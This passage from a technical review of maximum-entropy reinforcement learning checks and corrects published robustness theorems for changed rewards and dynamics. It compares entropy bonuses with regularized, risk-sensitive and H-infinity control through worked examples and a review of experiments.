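and it holds for every budget, not just for one. The reward theorem has the same omission, but there the guarantee was off by a constant amount. Here $\epsilon$ is inside an exponential, so the correction divides the guaranteed return by $e^{\epsilon}$.

The printed inequality fails in a case simple enough to check by hand. Suppose an episode has two steps, the reward is 1 at each step, and the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Suppose also that the outcomes of the actions are nearly certain, so the next-state entropy and the pessimistic reward are both about zero. The policy receives an entropy bonus of $\log 2$ at each step, so the printed bound is $\exp(2\log2+\log2)=8$. But the left side is a reward of 2 plus an entropy of $2\log2$, or about 3.39,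 whatever the dynamics are. The inequality holds only for budgets so small that the robust set is empty. With the missing term restored and two possible next states, the smallest budget whose robust set includes the training dynamics is about 2.77. The guaranteed return is then 0.5, which is a valid lower bound because the true return is 2.

The corrected inequality also has only the return on the left, whereas the printed version has the return plus the policy entropy. The proof bounds the return alone. With discrete actions, adding the entropy keeps the inequality valid because entropy is never negative. With continuous actions, entropy can be negative, as it is at SAC's usual target, and then the proof covers only the return.

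In Theorem 3.3 of their paper on state entropy, Ashlag and colleagues include the budget in the exponent of their own bound on changed dynamics. The ICLR page for Eysenbach and Levine's paper has no correction, and there appears to be no public erratum or reply from them. Their abstract's claim that MaxEnt RL maximises a lower bound on a robust objective still holds. For a fixed budget, $\epsilon$ is the same for every policy, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy has the best guarantee.

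### Which changes the robust set contains

The proof also assumes that unchanged dynamics satisfy the constraint for any positive budget, which is false under the paper's definition of divergence. When the old and new probabilities are equal, every ratio is 1, so with $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ possible next states, the double sum equals $|A||S|$. The divergence of the training dynamics from themselves is therefore $T\log(|A||S|)$, not zero.

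The original dynamics are also not the closest dynamics to themselves under $D$. Suppose each of two actions sends the puck to spot 1 with probability 0.9 and to spot 2 with probability 0.1. The adversary changes these probabilities for both actions. The table gives the divergence for a single step, calculated from the formula for $D$.

| Chance of spot 1 under the new dynamics | Divergence |
|---|---|
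| 0.99 | 3.08 |
| 0.90 (unchanged) | 1.39 |
| 0.75 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 |
| 0 or 1 | infinite |

Dynamics that are noisier than the training dynamics have the lowest divergence. Making the outcome more predictable, with a 99% chance of spot 1, has a higher divergence than reversing the odds. The formula has the new probability in the denominator, so the divergence is large when an outcome seen in training becomes rare and infinite when it becomes impossible.

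This excludes the paper's motivating example, a solid barrier across the table. The barrier makes some movements of the puck impossible that were possible in training, so no finite budget covers the change if the agent visits states next to the barrier. A finite budget could cover a barrier that stops the puck only half of the time. The problem is worse in a simulator that computes one exact next state from each state and action. Any change to the outcome of an action the agent takes then makes the divergence infinite if the states are discrete, and if they are continuous, the transitions have no probability densities to compare.

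Eysenbach and Levine suggest covering changes in reward and dynamics together by adding the reward to what the agent observes, so that a change in reward becomes a change in the next state. But this works only for noisy rewards. If the reward for a given state and action is a fixed number, changing it makes the old observation impossible, and the penalty is again infinite.

The authors were aware that the proof says little about the size of the budget. It establishes only that some $\epsilon$ exists, and they note that an $\epsilon$ of zero would make the theorem vacuous. Lemma 4.3 is their answer. They solve the constraint for $\epsilon$ at the adversary's best choice and obtain

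$$\epsilon=T\,\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\big[-\log\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]\ \ge\ T\,\mathbb E\big[\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

The inequality holds for discrete states because no probability exceeds one, so the first term cannot be negative. The lemma seems to mean that a more random policy is robust to a larger set of changes.

The lemma's lower limit on the budget is too low to prove that the robust set contains any dynamics. For each action, the ratios $p/\tilde p$ add up to at least 1, so no dynamics have a divergence below $T\log|A|$, while a policy's entropy is at most $\log|A|$ per step. If a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for ten steps, the lemma gives a budget of at least 3.25, but the smallest divergence any dynamics can have is 6.93. The policy entropy also cancels out when the lemma's formula for $\epsilon$ is substituted into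 the corrected bound, because it adds the same amount to $J$ and $\epsilon$.

### The linear-Gaussian example

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the theorem with a task in which states and actions are single numbers between −10 and 10. The next state is $As+Ba$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is $s^2$. The adversary shifts the next state by $\beta$ and raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt2$. According to the paper, the robust set includes every shift that satisfies

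$$\tfrac12\beta^2+\log(8\sqrt\pi)+\log20\le\epsilon.$$

Redoing the integral gives a different constant. If $x$ is the distance of the next state from its expected value in training, the ratio of the densities is

$$\frac{p}{\tilde p}=\sqrt2\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x+\beta)^2}{4}+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\Big).$$

Integrating over next states gives $\sqrt{8\pi}\,e^{\beta^2/2}$, if one ignores the edges of the range, and integrating over actions multiplies this by 20. The condition is therefore

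$$\tfrac12\beta^2+\log\sqrt{8\pi}+\log20\le\frac{\epsilon}{T},$$

where the two constants add up to 4.61 instead of the printed 5.65. The authors wrote 2 where the first factor should be $\sqrt2$, and gained another factor of 2 in the last line. They also printed $\epsilon$ for $\epsilon/T$, although the condition applies to each step. The wrong constant makes a shift look more expensive than it is, while the missing $T$ makes it look cheaper, and in all but the shortest episodes the second error is much the larger.

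The choice of $\sqrt2$ is the most favourable one for the case without a shift, because the dynamics with the lowest possible divergence have the same mean as the training dynamics and a standard deviation of exactly $\sqrt2$. The paper notes that the penalty would be infinite if the adversary kept the original noise level. On an unbounded line this applies to the training dynamics too, so a robust set with a finite budget would include noisier versions of the environment but exclude the environment itself. Within the range from −10 to 10, the unchanged dynamics have a divergence of 5.99 per step. A shift of 1 has a divergence of 5.11 if the adversary also raises the noise, but about 13.5 if it leaves the noise alone and the expected next state is 0. A tilted table or a miscalibrated motor would produce roughly the second kind of change, a lasting shift with no extra noise.

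The corrected bound can now be evaluated. A uniform policy has an entropy of $\log20$, or 3.00 nats, and the training noise has an entropy of 1.42 nats. No policy has a higher entropy. Let $g$ be the geometric mean of the reward under the training dynamics, meaning the exponential of the average log reward. With the smallest budget that admits a shift of $\beta$, the guarantee for the uniform policy is

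$$\mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde p}[R]\ \ge\ T\,g\,\exp\!\big(-T(0.193+\tfrac12\beta^2)\big).$$

The next table shows what fraction of $Tg$ remains.

| Shift $\beta$ | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.14 | $4\times10^{-9}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.04 | $2\times10^{-14}$ |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | $8\times10^{-31}$ |

At a shift of 1 (one standard deviation of the training noise), the guarantee halves with every step. If the reward were 1 at every step, the return over ten steps would be 10 under any dynamics, but the theorem would guarantee only 0.01. The guarantee is weaker for less random policies. With SAC's usual amount of randomness (about 18% of the range), the guaranteed fraction after ten steps is about $4\times10^{-11}$.

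Since all rewards are positive, the return is always at least $T$ times the smallest reward, and the theorem is informative only when it guarantees more than that. With a shift of 1 and ten steps, this requires the geometric mean reward to be over a thousand times the smallest reward. The example meets this condition only because its smallest reward is zero, which the theorem strictly does not allow. In a task with penalties, a designer has to add a constant to make all the rewards positive, and a larger constant brings the ratio of the geometric mean reward to the smallest reward closer to one.

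### Where entropy helps the bound

In this example, the step that introduces the entropy doubles the exponent in the uniform policy's guarantee. The second use of Jensen's inequality already gives a lower bound on the return, which depends on the adversary's change only through the average of $\log p-\log\tilde p$. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For the Gaussian change it is $0.097+\beta^2/4$ per step, half the exponent in the final guarantee. At a shift of 1 and ten steps, the intermediate bound guarantees 1/32 of $Tg$, while the final one guarantees 1/1,024. The intermediate bound also holds for every policy, including deterministic ones.

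Eysenbach and Levine's robust set differs from the sets common in earlier work, which use the KL divergence or the $H_\infty$ framework of control theory, and they warn that MaxEnt RL may not be robust to those. The first two steps of their proof do give a guarantee for a KL set. But when the budget limits the KL divergence along the policy's own path, the policy with the highest average log reward has the best guarantee, regardless of its entropy.

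Entropy does help when the adversary can concentrate its changes on one action. In a simple example, an agent makes a single push, left or right, which in training lands on a spot worth 4 or a spot worth 1 with equal probability. Both directions have an expected reward of 2.5. The adversary has a budget of 2.02. If the agent always pushes left, the adversary uses the whole budget on that direction and cuts the chance of the better spot to 10%, which reduces the expected reward to 1.30. If the agent picks a direction at random, the adversary has to change both and can lower the chance only to about 16%, which reduces the expected reward to 1.47. The corrected theorem guarantees 0.53 for the first policy and 1.06 for the second. These bounds rank the policies correctly, but both are well below the true worst case, and the first is below the smallest possible reward.

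The protection against changed dynamics therefore resembles the protection against changed rewards. It works against a change that the adversary can target at the action the agent prefers, such as a patch of glue on the left side of the table, but not against a heavier puck. In the linear-Gaussian example, the shift is the same for every action, so the entropy step only weakens the guarantee.

Ashlag and colleagues reach a related conclusion by comparing how often the agent visits each state under the old and new dynamics, so their bound does not multiply probability ratios along an episode. In the earlier case where the chance of the better spot fell from a half to a quarter, their formula at a temperature of 1 guarantees an average reward of 1.5 per step for an episode of any length. The true average is 1.75, and the first two steps of Eysenbach and Levine's proof guarantee 0.475 per step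 for a ten-step episode. Ashlag and colleagues' measure of divergence is also zero when the dynamics are unchanged.

Ashlag and colleagues show that, in this framework, adding policy entropy at the same temperature as state entropy leaves the robust set unchanged and lowers the guaranteed return, unless the policy is already uniform. They do not claim that their bound is tight, so a lower guarantee does not prove a lower worst-case return, and they accept that policy entropy may help in practice. For the same reason, the policy with the best guarantee under Theorem 4.2 may not be the most robust, because the gap between the guarantee and the actual worst-case return can differ between policies.

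### Training on the pessimistic reward

To apply the theorem, a designer would have to train the agent on the pessimistic reward. Eysenbach and Levine identify the next-state entropy as an obstacle, since it is hard to estimate when the noise varies from place to place. SAC does not learn a model of the dynamics, so it does not estimate this entropy.

The term can also lead to strange behaviour, because it gives the agent a bonus for choosing actions with unpredictable outcomes. Suppose the puck could slide across a dusty patch, where it is equally likely to end up in any of four places, or across a clean patch, where its path is nearly certain. The agent receives a bonus of $\log4$, or 1.39, for every step on the dusty patch. In a ten-step episode, the reward for a step on the clean patch would have to be about a million times higher to offset this bonus.

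The factor $1/T$ causes trouble even when the noise is constant, because the log rewards are averaged over the episode while the entropy bonuses are summed. In an episode of 1,000 steps with two actions and rewards between 0.1 and 10, the best and worst behaviour differ by at most 4.6 in total pessimistic reward, but a uniform policy collects 693 nats of entropy. The optimal agent will therefore give up at most 4.6 nats of entropy. If it spreads this loss evenly, it chooses between its two actions with odds of about 55 to 45 at every step. It could instead make a few important decisions almost deterministically and leave the rest to chance, which might work for choosing a route but not for keeping a walking robot upright. In effect, the theorem sets the temperature to the episode length for an agent that trains on the log reward.

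Most users train on the task reward itself, as the SAC papers do. Eysenbach and Levine point out that the theorem also covers this case, because an agent trained on a reward $r$ has a guarantee for the reward whose pessimistic version is $r$. When the noise is constant, that reward is proportional to $\exp(Tr)$. In an episode of $T = 100$ steps, a difference of 0.1 in $r$ becomes a ratio of about 22,000 in $\exp(Tr)$. The highest reward in an episode then accounts for nearly all of the exponentiated return, so a policy can do well by that measure with one very good moment, even if it fails at the rest of the task.

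## What entropy cannot guarantee, and what robust control does instead

A better proof might tighten Eysenbach and Levine's lower bound for changed dynamics, but it could not produce an exact result like the one for rewards. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no bonus computed from the policy and the training dynamics alone can equal the loss that changed dynamics cause. That loss also depends on the reward, because reaching a different state matters only if some states are worth more than others. Robust control methods account for this by penalising a policy according to the values of the states it might reach.

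### Why no exact result exists

Let $\Omega(\pi,p)$ be any bonus or penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics and is not always zero. Policy entropy fits this description at any positive temperature, with or without added constants, and so does state entropy, which measures how evenly the agent's visits are spread over states. According to Theorem 4.1 of the paper, no robust set $\mathcal P(p,\pi)$ of changed dynamics satisfies

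$$\min_{\tilde p\in\mathcal P(p,\pi)}G(\pi;\tilde p,r)=G(\pi;p,r)+\Omega(\pi,p)$$

for every reward $r$. The theorem allows the set to depend on the policy, as Eysenbach and Levine's does.

The proof uses a reward that equals a constant $c$ at every step. If $G$ is the average reward per step, the return is $c$ whatever the dynamics are. The left side of the equation is then $c$ and the right side is $c+\Omega(\pi,p)$, so $\Omega(\pi,p)$ must be zero for every policy and all nominal dynamics, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument does not apply to the theorem about rewards, because an adversary who controls the reward can lower a constant reward.

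Two objectives can have different values and still share a best policy, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the MaxEnt policy solves some robust problem with changed dynamics. A short argument, which is not in the paper, mostly rules this out. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every worst-case return by ten, so it doesn't change which policy is the most robust, but it makes the MaxEnt policy less random. Unless the MaxEnt policies at different reward scales all have the same worst-case return, no single set of changed dynamics can have the MaxEnt policy as its solution at every scale.

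A lower bound is still possible because it only has to stay below the worst-case return. However, a bound of the form "return plus an entropy term" cannot hold for all rewards, because if the rewards are large enough, the loss from changed dynamics exceeds any fixed entropy term. The known proofs avoid this problem by taking the logarithm of the reward. Multiplying the reward by ten then adds $\log 10$ inside the exponential, which multiplies the guaranteed return by ten.

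### Local and global adversaries

Ashlag and colleagues also compare the adversaries behind the two kinds of entropy, starting with changed rewards. Under policy entropy, the adversary's worst reward in a state depends only on the probabilities of the actions in that state, so they describe this adversary as locally informed. Under state entropy, the adversary knows the share of time $d(s)$ that the agent spends in each of the $S$ states, which is global information. It lowers the average reward in a state by

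$$\alpha\log\big(S\,d(s)\big)+\epsilon ,$$

so it cuts most where the agent spends most of its time. (The published formula omits the term $\alpha\log S$, just as the one for policy entropy omits $\alpha\log A$.)

Suppose a tabular environment has two equally good corridors to the goal, each containing half of the $S$ states. An agent that spreads its time evenly over the left corridor and never enters the right one has state entropy $\log(S/2)$. With a budget of zero, its guaranteed return is $0.69\alpha$ below its training return. If the agent instead spreads its time evenly over both corridors, its guaranteed return equals its training return.

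Using both corridors adds much less to policy entropy. A random choice between them adds only 0.69 nats, the entropy of one coin flip, however long the corridors are. The agent gets the same bonus for choosing at random between two motor commands that have almost the same effect. A policy can therefore have high entropy and still follow one route, which agrees with Ashlag and colleagues' view that policy entropy "typically spreads randomness along a single dominant trajectory".

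For changed dynamics, their Theorem 3.3 gives a lower bound that uses state entropy. Let $\tilde d(s)$ be the share of time that the same policy spends in state $s$ under the changed dynamics. The theorem states that

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb E_{\tilde d}[r]\ \ge\ \exp\Big(\mathbb E_{d}[\log r]+\alpha\big(\mathcal H(d)-\log S\big)-\epsilon\Big),$$

where the minimum covers all dynamics that satisfy

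$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_s\Big(\frac{d(s)}{\tilde d(s)}\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big)\le\epsilon .$$

This bound can be close to the true worst case, as an example with two states shows. The agent spends 90% of its time in a state with reward 4 and the rest in a state with reward 1. At a temperature of 1 and a budget of zero, the robust set contains all dynamics under which the agent spends between 50% and 90% of its time in the better state. The true worst-case average reward is 2.50, and the theorem guarantees 2.41. But if both states have a reward of 4, the true worst case is 4 and the guarantee is only 2.77. A constant reward always leaves such a gap, because the entropy term lowers the guarantee even though changed dynamics do no harm.

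Like Eysenbach and Levine's robust set, this set excludes solid walls on the agent's usual path, because $\tilde d(s)$ is zero wherever there is a wall. Such walls are the main type of change in the paper's experiments, so the theorem cannot explain the results.

State entropy is also harder to estimate than policy entropy. The standard method uses the distances between visited states, and its error shrinks as $n^{-1/D}$, where $n$ is the number of sampled trajectories and $D$ is the number of dimensions of the state. The error for policy entropy shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many trajectories for policy entropy, and about 1,000 times as many for state entropy when the state has ten dimensions. Researchers often reduce $D$ by measuring the entropy of a few chosen features.

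Estimating state entropy from too few trajectories can even reverse the effect of the bonus. Ashlag and colleagues describe a grid of two rows and six columns in which an agent estimates its entropy from one trajectory at a time. The longest path to the goal visits the most states in a single trajectory, so the agent gets the highest estimate by always taking that path, and it learns one poor route instead of several good ones.

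### The worst outcomes

A designer may care less about changed dynamics than about bad luck under the original ones. A common measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at a level of 10% is the average return over the worst 10% of episodes. Theorem 4.2 of the same paper shows that entropy can make this measure worse by any amount. For every positive temperature and every level, there is a task in which the policy trained with an entropy bonus has a CVaR lower than that of the ordinary optimal policy by whatever amount one chooses. The result covers both policy entropy and state entropy. (The paper's printed definition of CVaR averages the best outcomes, but the proof uses the worst.)

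The proof uses a choice between a safe action and a risky one with almost the same expected return. Suppose the safe action always returns 10, and the risky one returns −80 one time in ten and about 19.9 otherwise, for an average of 9.9. The ordinary agent always takes the safe action. At a temperature of 1, the MaxEnt agent takes the risky action 47.5% of the time. Its average return is 9.95, but the average over its worst 10% of episodes (the CVaR) is −32.75, compared with 10 for the ordinary agent. If the bad outcome returns −800 instead of −80, and the good outcome improves enough to keep the risky action's average at 9.9, the MaxEnt agent's CVaR falls to about −375.

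The proof also interprets CVaR as a measure of robustness. At the 10% level, CVaR equals the lowest expected return that an adversary can cause by making some episodes up to ten times as likely. In the example, a change in dynamics has exactly this effect. If the risky route starts to fail every time, the MaxEnt agent's average return drops to −32.75, while the ordinary agent still gets 10. A MaxEnt agent can therefore be far less robust to changed dynamics than an agent trained without the entropy bonus.

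The MaxEnt agent can also be more robust than the ordinary agent. If the risky route returns 10.1 on average, the ordinary agent always takes it, and its worst 10% of episodes average −80. The MaxEnt agent sometimes takes the safe route, so its worst 10% average −37.25. The entropy bonus does not depend on how widely returns vary, so when two routes have nearly equal average returns, as here, it helps or hurts depending on which route is slightly better in training.

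### A penalty that depends on the values

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) start from a robust problem and derive the penalty that solves it exactly. This penalty depends only on the policy when only the reward can change, but also on the value function when the dynamics can change too. They consider the link that Eysenbach and Levine found between entropy and changed dynamics weak and limited to specific robust sets.

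In their main example, the adversary changes the table of transition probabilities for each state, which has one entry for each pair of action and next state. The squares of the changes may add up to at most $\kappa^2$. If the reward is fixed, the worst-case value of a policy satisfies

$$V(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big]-\kappa\gamma\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|\,\|V\| .$$

Here $\|V\|$ is the Euclidean norm of the vector of state values. The norm of the action-probability vector, $\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|$, is 1 for a deterministic policy and $1/\sqrt A$ for a uniform one, so this penalty does favour randomness.

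As written, the penalty is positive even when the reward is constant, which seems to conflict with the proof by Ashlag and colleagues. This happens because the robust set allows changes after which the probabilities no longer add up to one. If the adversary must keep the total at one, and the changes are too small to make any probability negative, the same calculation gives $\|V-\bar V\|$ in place of $\|V\|$, where $\bar V$ is the average value over all states. The corrected penalty is zero when all states have the same value.

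Unlike an entropy bonus, the corrected penalty depends on how much the outcomes differ in value. Suppose that the puck can land in one of two spots and the arm has two possible pushes, with $\kappa=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If the spots have values 10 and 0, the penalty is 0.64 for a deterministic policy and 0.45 for a uniform one. If the values are 10 and 9, the penalties are 0.064 and 0.045. Choosing uniformly therefore lowers the penalty ten times as much in the first case, although its entropy bonus is $0.69\alpha$ in both.

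As with Eysenbach and Levine's bound, randomness helps only because the adversary can concentrate a shared budget on one action. If each action has its own budget, the loss is the same however the agent randomizes among its actions. Derman and colleagues note that in that case some deterministic policy is optimal.

The penalty also reduces computation. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a standard robust method that solves the adversary's problem at every step. The two methods gave the same values. But the convergence proof requires $\kappa$ to be less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt S)$, among other conditions. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is about 0.001, so after any action the adversary can shift less than a thousandth of the probability from one next state to another.

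The 2021 method requires a model of the dynamics. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends it with algorithms that learn from experience. One of them uses neural networks and estimates the value term when there are too many states to list.

### Exponentials over next states

Risk-sensitive control is an older approach that uses almost the same formula as MaxEnt RL but applies it to a different part of the problem. Instead of the expected return $\mathbb E[R]$, the agent maximises

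$$-\frac1\theta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\theta R}\big],\qquad \theta>0 .$$

For small $\theta$, this is approximately the expected return minus $\theta/2$ times its variance. In 1973, David Jacobson connected the exponential criterion to games against an adversary. Peter Whittle developed the theory for control engineering, and the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used it to study decisions based on models that might be wrong.

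When the agent plans one step at a time, the exponential acts on the values of the next states:

$$-\frac1\theta\log\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[e^{-\theta V(s')}\big]=\min_{\tilde p}\Big[\mathbb E_{s'\sim\tilde p}[V(s')]+\frac1\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p)\Big].$$

On the right side, an adversary chooses new dynamics $\tilde p$ and is penalized for their KL divergence from the old ones. Its best choice is proportional to $p\,e^{-\theta V}$, which makes low-value next states more likely. If the KL divergence is at most $\epsilon$, the expected value of the next state is at least the left side minus $\epsilon/\theta$. When all the next states have the same value, the left side equals that value, which is consistent with the proof about constant rewards.

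In MaxEnt RL, the soft value of a state, $\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, is a softened maximum over the agent's actions. MaxEnt RL takes an ordinary average over next states, which the agent does not control, so a dangerous outcome counts only in proportion to its probability in training. Risk-sensitive control instead uses a softened minimum over next states.

In a one-step example, a risky push is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while a safe push is always worth 8. With $\theta=0.2$, the adversary's best choice raises the risky push's chance of failure from 10% to 45%. The risky push then has a risk-sensitive value of 7.53, which is less than 8, so the agent chooses the safe push. The table compares three agents.

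| Agent | Chance of the risky push | Return in training | Return if the risky push fails 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 9.00 | 5.49 |
| MaxEnt, temperature 1 | 73% | 8.73 | 6.17 |
| Risk-sensitive, $\theta=0.2$ | 0% | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The MaxEnt agent does a little better than the ordinary agent after the change, but only because it happens to choose the safe push 27% of the time. It would split its choices between the two pushes in the same way if the other push were the dangerous one.

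An algorithm can use both mechanisms. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, do so for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Their update is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\Big[\alpha\log\mathbb E_{a'\sim\mu}\,e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha}\Big],$$

where $\mathcal P$ is a set of learned models and $\mu$ is a reference policy. The exponential acts on the actions, and a separate minimum over the models provides the robustness. The penalty for departing from $\mu$ is there to make the problem easier to solve. After each round, the algorithm replaces $\mu$ with the latest policy, and Lin and colleagues prove that the policies converge to a solution of the robust problem without the penalty.

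Other recent work treats control as matching a target distribution over trajectories, in which lower-cost trajectories are exponentially more likely. MaxEnt RL can be formulated equivalently in this way, with the KL divergence measuring the mismatch. In *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026) replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. They prove that minimising it is equivalent to risk-sensitive control if the order is $1+\lambda\theta$. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the target favour low-cost trajectories more strongly.

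The controller is risk-averse when the order of the Rényi divergence is above one, risk-seeking when it is below one, and indifferent to risk at one, where the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. The equivalence covers nonlinear systems, but only if noise enters through the same channels as the control input and the objective penalizes control more in directions with less noise. Kataoka and colleagues leave methods for solving the problem to future work.

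### A linear example

In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. Engineers can solve such problems exactly, so they allow a clean comparison of the two approaches. Let the state be the puck's distance $x$ from a target line, and let

$$x'=x+u+w,\qquad \text{cost}=x^2+u^2 ,$$

where $u$ is the push and $w$ is random noise with variance 1. Without discounting, the future cost from state $x$ is $Px^2$ plus a constant, for some number $P$. The soft value of an action is then

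$$Q(x,u)=-x^2-u^2-P(x+u)^2+\text{constant}.$$

Because $Q$ is quadratic in $u$, the MaxEnt policy, which is proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, is a Gaussian distribution with

$$\text{mean}=-\frac{P}{1+P}\,x,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\alpha}{2(1+P)} .$$

Substituting the mean action back into the cost gives $P^2-P-1=0$, so $P=1.618$. The mean push is $-0.618x$ and the variance is $0.191\alpha$, so the temperature $\alpha$ affects only the variance. Since the policy has the same entropy in every state, the entropy bonus adds a constant to the objective and gives the agent no reason to prefer one state to another.

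The same holds for linear-quadratic problems with any number of dimensions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) restate this result in *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR* and check it on a system with five state variables. They trained a version of SAC with a more flexible policy at temperatures from 0.1 to 5, and the mean and covariance of the learned actions were close to those of the exact solution at every temperature.

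An $H_\infty$ controller instead assumes that an adversary chooses $w$ at every step. The adversary tries to maximise the total of $x^2+u^2-\gamma_w^2w^2$, where $\gamma_w$ is the attenuation level (the subscript distinguishes it from the discount factor). The equation for $P$ becomes

$$P=1+\frac{P}{1+P-P/\gamma_w^2}.$$

With $\gamma_w^2=4$, this gives $P^2-P-\tfrac43=0$, so $P=1.758$ and the push is $-0.758x$. Risk-sensitive control with $\theta=1/8$ gives the same push. The exponential over next states in risk-sensitive control therefore changes how the controller responds to $x$, unlike the exponential over actions in maximum-entropy RL, which only adds noise to that response.

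The attenuation level of 2 guarantees that, starting from $x=0$, the total cost is at most four times the total of $w^2$. The ordinary controller already meets this bound, with a worst-case ratio of 3.62. The $H_\infty$ controller lowers the ratio to 2.74, and a push of $-x$ achieves the lowest possible ratio, 2.

The next table gives the average cost per step in the training environment and after three changes. The random noise has a variance of 1 in every row. The ordinary controller and the MaxEnt policy's mean action share a column because they are identical.

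| Environment | Ordinary, or MaxEnt mean action | MaxEnt with sampled actions, temperature 1 | $H_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.62 | 2.12 | 1.67 |
| Constant extra push of 1 | 5.24 | 5.74 | 4.41 |
| Distance grows by 30% per step without control | 2.58 | 3.27 | 2.23 |
| Motors 2.5 times as strong | 1.97 | 4.50 | 7.97 |

Sampling from the MaxEnt policy has a higher cost than using its mean action in every row. At SAC's usual entropy target of −1 nat, though, the variance is only about 0.008, which adds 0.02 to the cost in the unchanged environment. The $H_\infty$ controller is also robust only to certain changes. It does better against the constant push and the growing distance, but much worse when the motors become too strong, because its larger corrections overshoot.

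This example disproves the claim that an entropy bonus always makes the mean action more robust. It is much weaker evidence about nonlinear tasks, because a linear-quadratic problem has no features that let the bonus change the mean action. Each state has one best push, there are no alternative routes, and an error of a given size lowers the return by the same amount in every state. On a table with an edge, by contrast, both the entropy bonus and the agent's own noise can move the mean path away from the edge. Close to a balance point, however, many smooth tasks are approximately linear-quadratic. When a walking robot makes small corrections to stay upright, the bonus may therefore have little effect on its mean action, even if it changes which gait the robot learns.

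## Experiments by the authors of the dynamics proof

Many control tasks, unlike the linear example, have obstacles and several routes to the goal, so the entropy bonus can change what the agent learns. In experiments from 2021 and 2022, Eysenbach and Levine found that MaxEnt RL usually coped with changes in such tasks better than standard reinforcement learning. In three experiments the agents apparently differed only in temperature, so the entropy bonus probably caused the difference in performance. But none of the experiments tests the theorem about changed dynamics, and few show how entropy helped.

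The table lists the six experiments in which something other than the reward changed after training. All the MaxEnt agents used SAC.

| Task | Change at test | Agents compared | Test episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck | New barrier | Temperatures of 0.01 and 0.00001 | 100 | MaxEnt often gets past, standard RL almost always collides |
| Pressing a button | Button displaced | Temperatures of 10 and $10^{-100}$ | 10 | MaxEnt does better |
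| Pushing a puck | Puck knocked aside at step 20 | Several temperatures | 100 per size of knock | Only the highest temperature copes with larger knocks |
| Inserting a peg | Hole moved to the worst position | MaxEnt and standard RL | Not given | Both succeed up to 1 cm, only MaxEnt at 1.5 and 2 cm |
| Navigating in two dimensions | New L-shaped obstacle | MaxEnt and standard RL, the latter with and without added noise | Not given | MaxEnt often gets around, standard RL without noise always collides |
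| Moving three simulated bodies | Different masses | MaxEnt at two temperatures, DDPG and two adversarial methods | 30 per training run | MaxEnt at the higher temperature is "at least competitive" |

Eysenbach and Levine give the number of training runs for only one of the six experiments, the one with different masses, which used five runs. The results of the other experiments could depend on one lucky or unlucky run. More test episodes don't solve this problem, because they measure the same trained policy again.

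### Distance from the theory

The theorem about changed dynamics applies to an agent trained on the pessimistic reward, but Eysenbach and Levine don't mention using this reward in any experiment. They could not have used it as defined on the pusher task, because it includes the logarithm of the task's standard reward, which is a sum of penalties, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The agents almost certainly trained on the ordinary reward.

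For these agents, the theorem's guarantee covers only an exponentiated version of the reward, which is not a sensible measure of how well a robot pushes an object. The simulator is also deterministic, so the theorem's robust set excludes any change that affects the agent. The experiments can therefore show that MaxEnt RL is robust, but they can't show that the theorem explains this robustness.

Another experiment tested changed rewards and was closer to the theory. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four standard control tasks, with five random seeds and a temperature of 0.2. They compared SAC with fictitious play and SVG-0, a standard algorithm that also learns a stochastic policy. They scored each policy on its own worst-case reward, $r-\log\pi$. Standard RL and MaxEnt RL both earned high ordinary rewards, but only MaxEnt RL did well on the worst-case reward.

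This outcome was almost certain in advance because the score is reward plus policy entropy, which SAC maximises and SVG-0 does not. A nearly deterministic policy scores very low on this test even if it would do well on every reward a designer might plausibly choose.

### A barrier across the table

The barrier in the pusher task consists of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, in a diagonal row about 13 cm long. It stands across the direct line from the puck's starting position to the goal, roughly halfway along. The agent can't observe the barrier, so it can't steer around it on purpose. The standard agent always pushed the puck along the same route, while the MaxEnt agent used many routes, some of which happened to avoid the barrier.

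Eysenbach and Levine describe the standard agent as TD3 in the main text, but as SAC with the temperature lowered to 0.00001 in the appendix. These descriptions are incompatible, because TD3 has a deterministic actor and differs from SAC in several respects. The appendix description is probably right, since it is more specific and includes a reason for the choice, "to avoid introducing any confounding factors". If so, the standard agent differs from the maximum-entropy agent only in temperature, and the experiment is good evidence that entropy helped. Later researchers have repeated the pusher task with other algorithms.

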